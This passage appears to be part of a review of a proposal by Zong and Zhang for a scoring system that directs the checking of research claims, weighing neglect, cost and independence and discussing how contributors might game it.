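For example, suppose two claims differ only in neglect and cost. One has had many checks and scores 0.1 for neglect. The other has had almost none and scores 0.9, but costs three times as much to check. The neglected claim still gets three times the priority. This addresses a weakness of relying on volunteers and journalists, who tend to look at prominent work. The independence term would also lower the priority of a second check by someone who uses the same model as the first checker.

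Zong and Zhang propose a consortium to run the system but do not say who would pay for it. They suggest pilot projects to test whether the scores direct effort well. They acknowledge that people could flood the record with worthless papers, and that the system would fail if it rewarded the number of checks over the evidence in them. Contributors could also flood the record with summaries, since an AI can produce a plausible summary of a paper in seconds. Reproductions are safer to reward because another researcher can rerun the code and compare the output. Credit for the lower levels of checking would need another safeguard, such as occasionally including a paper with a planted error.
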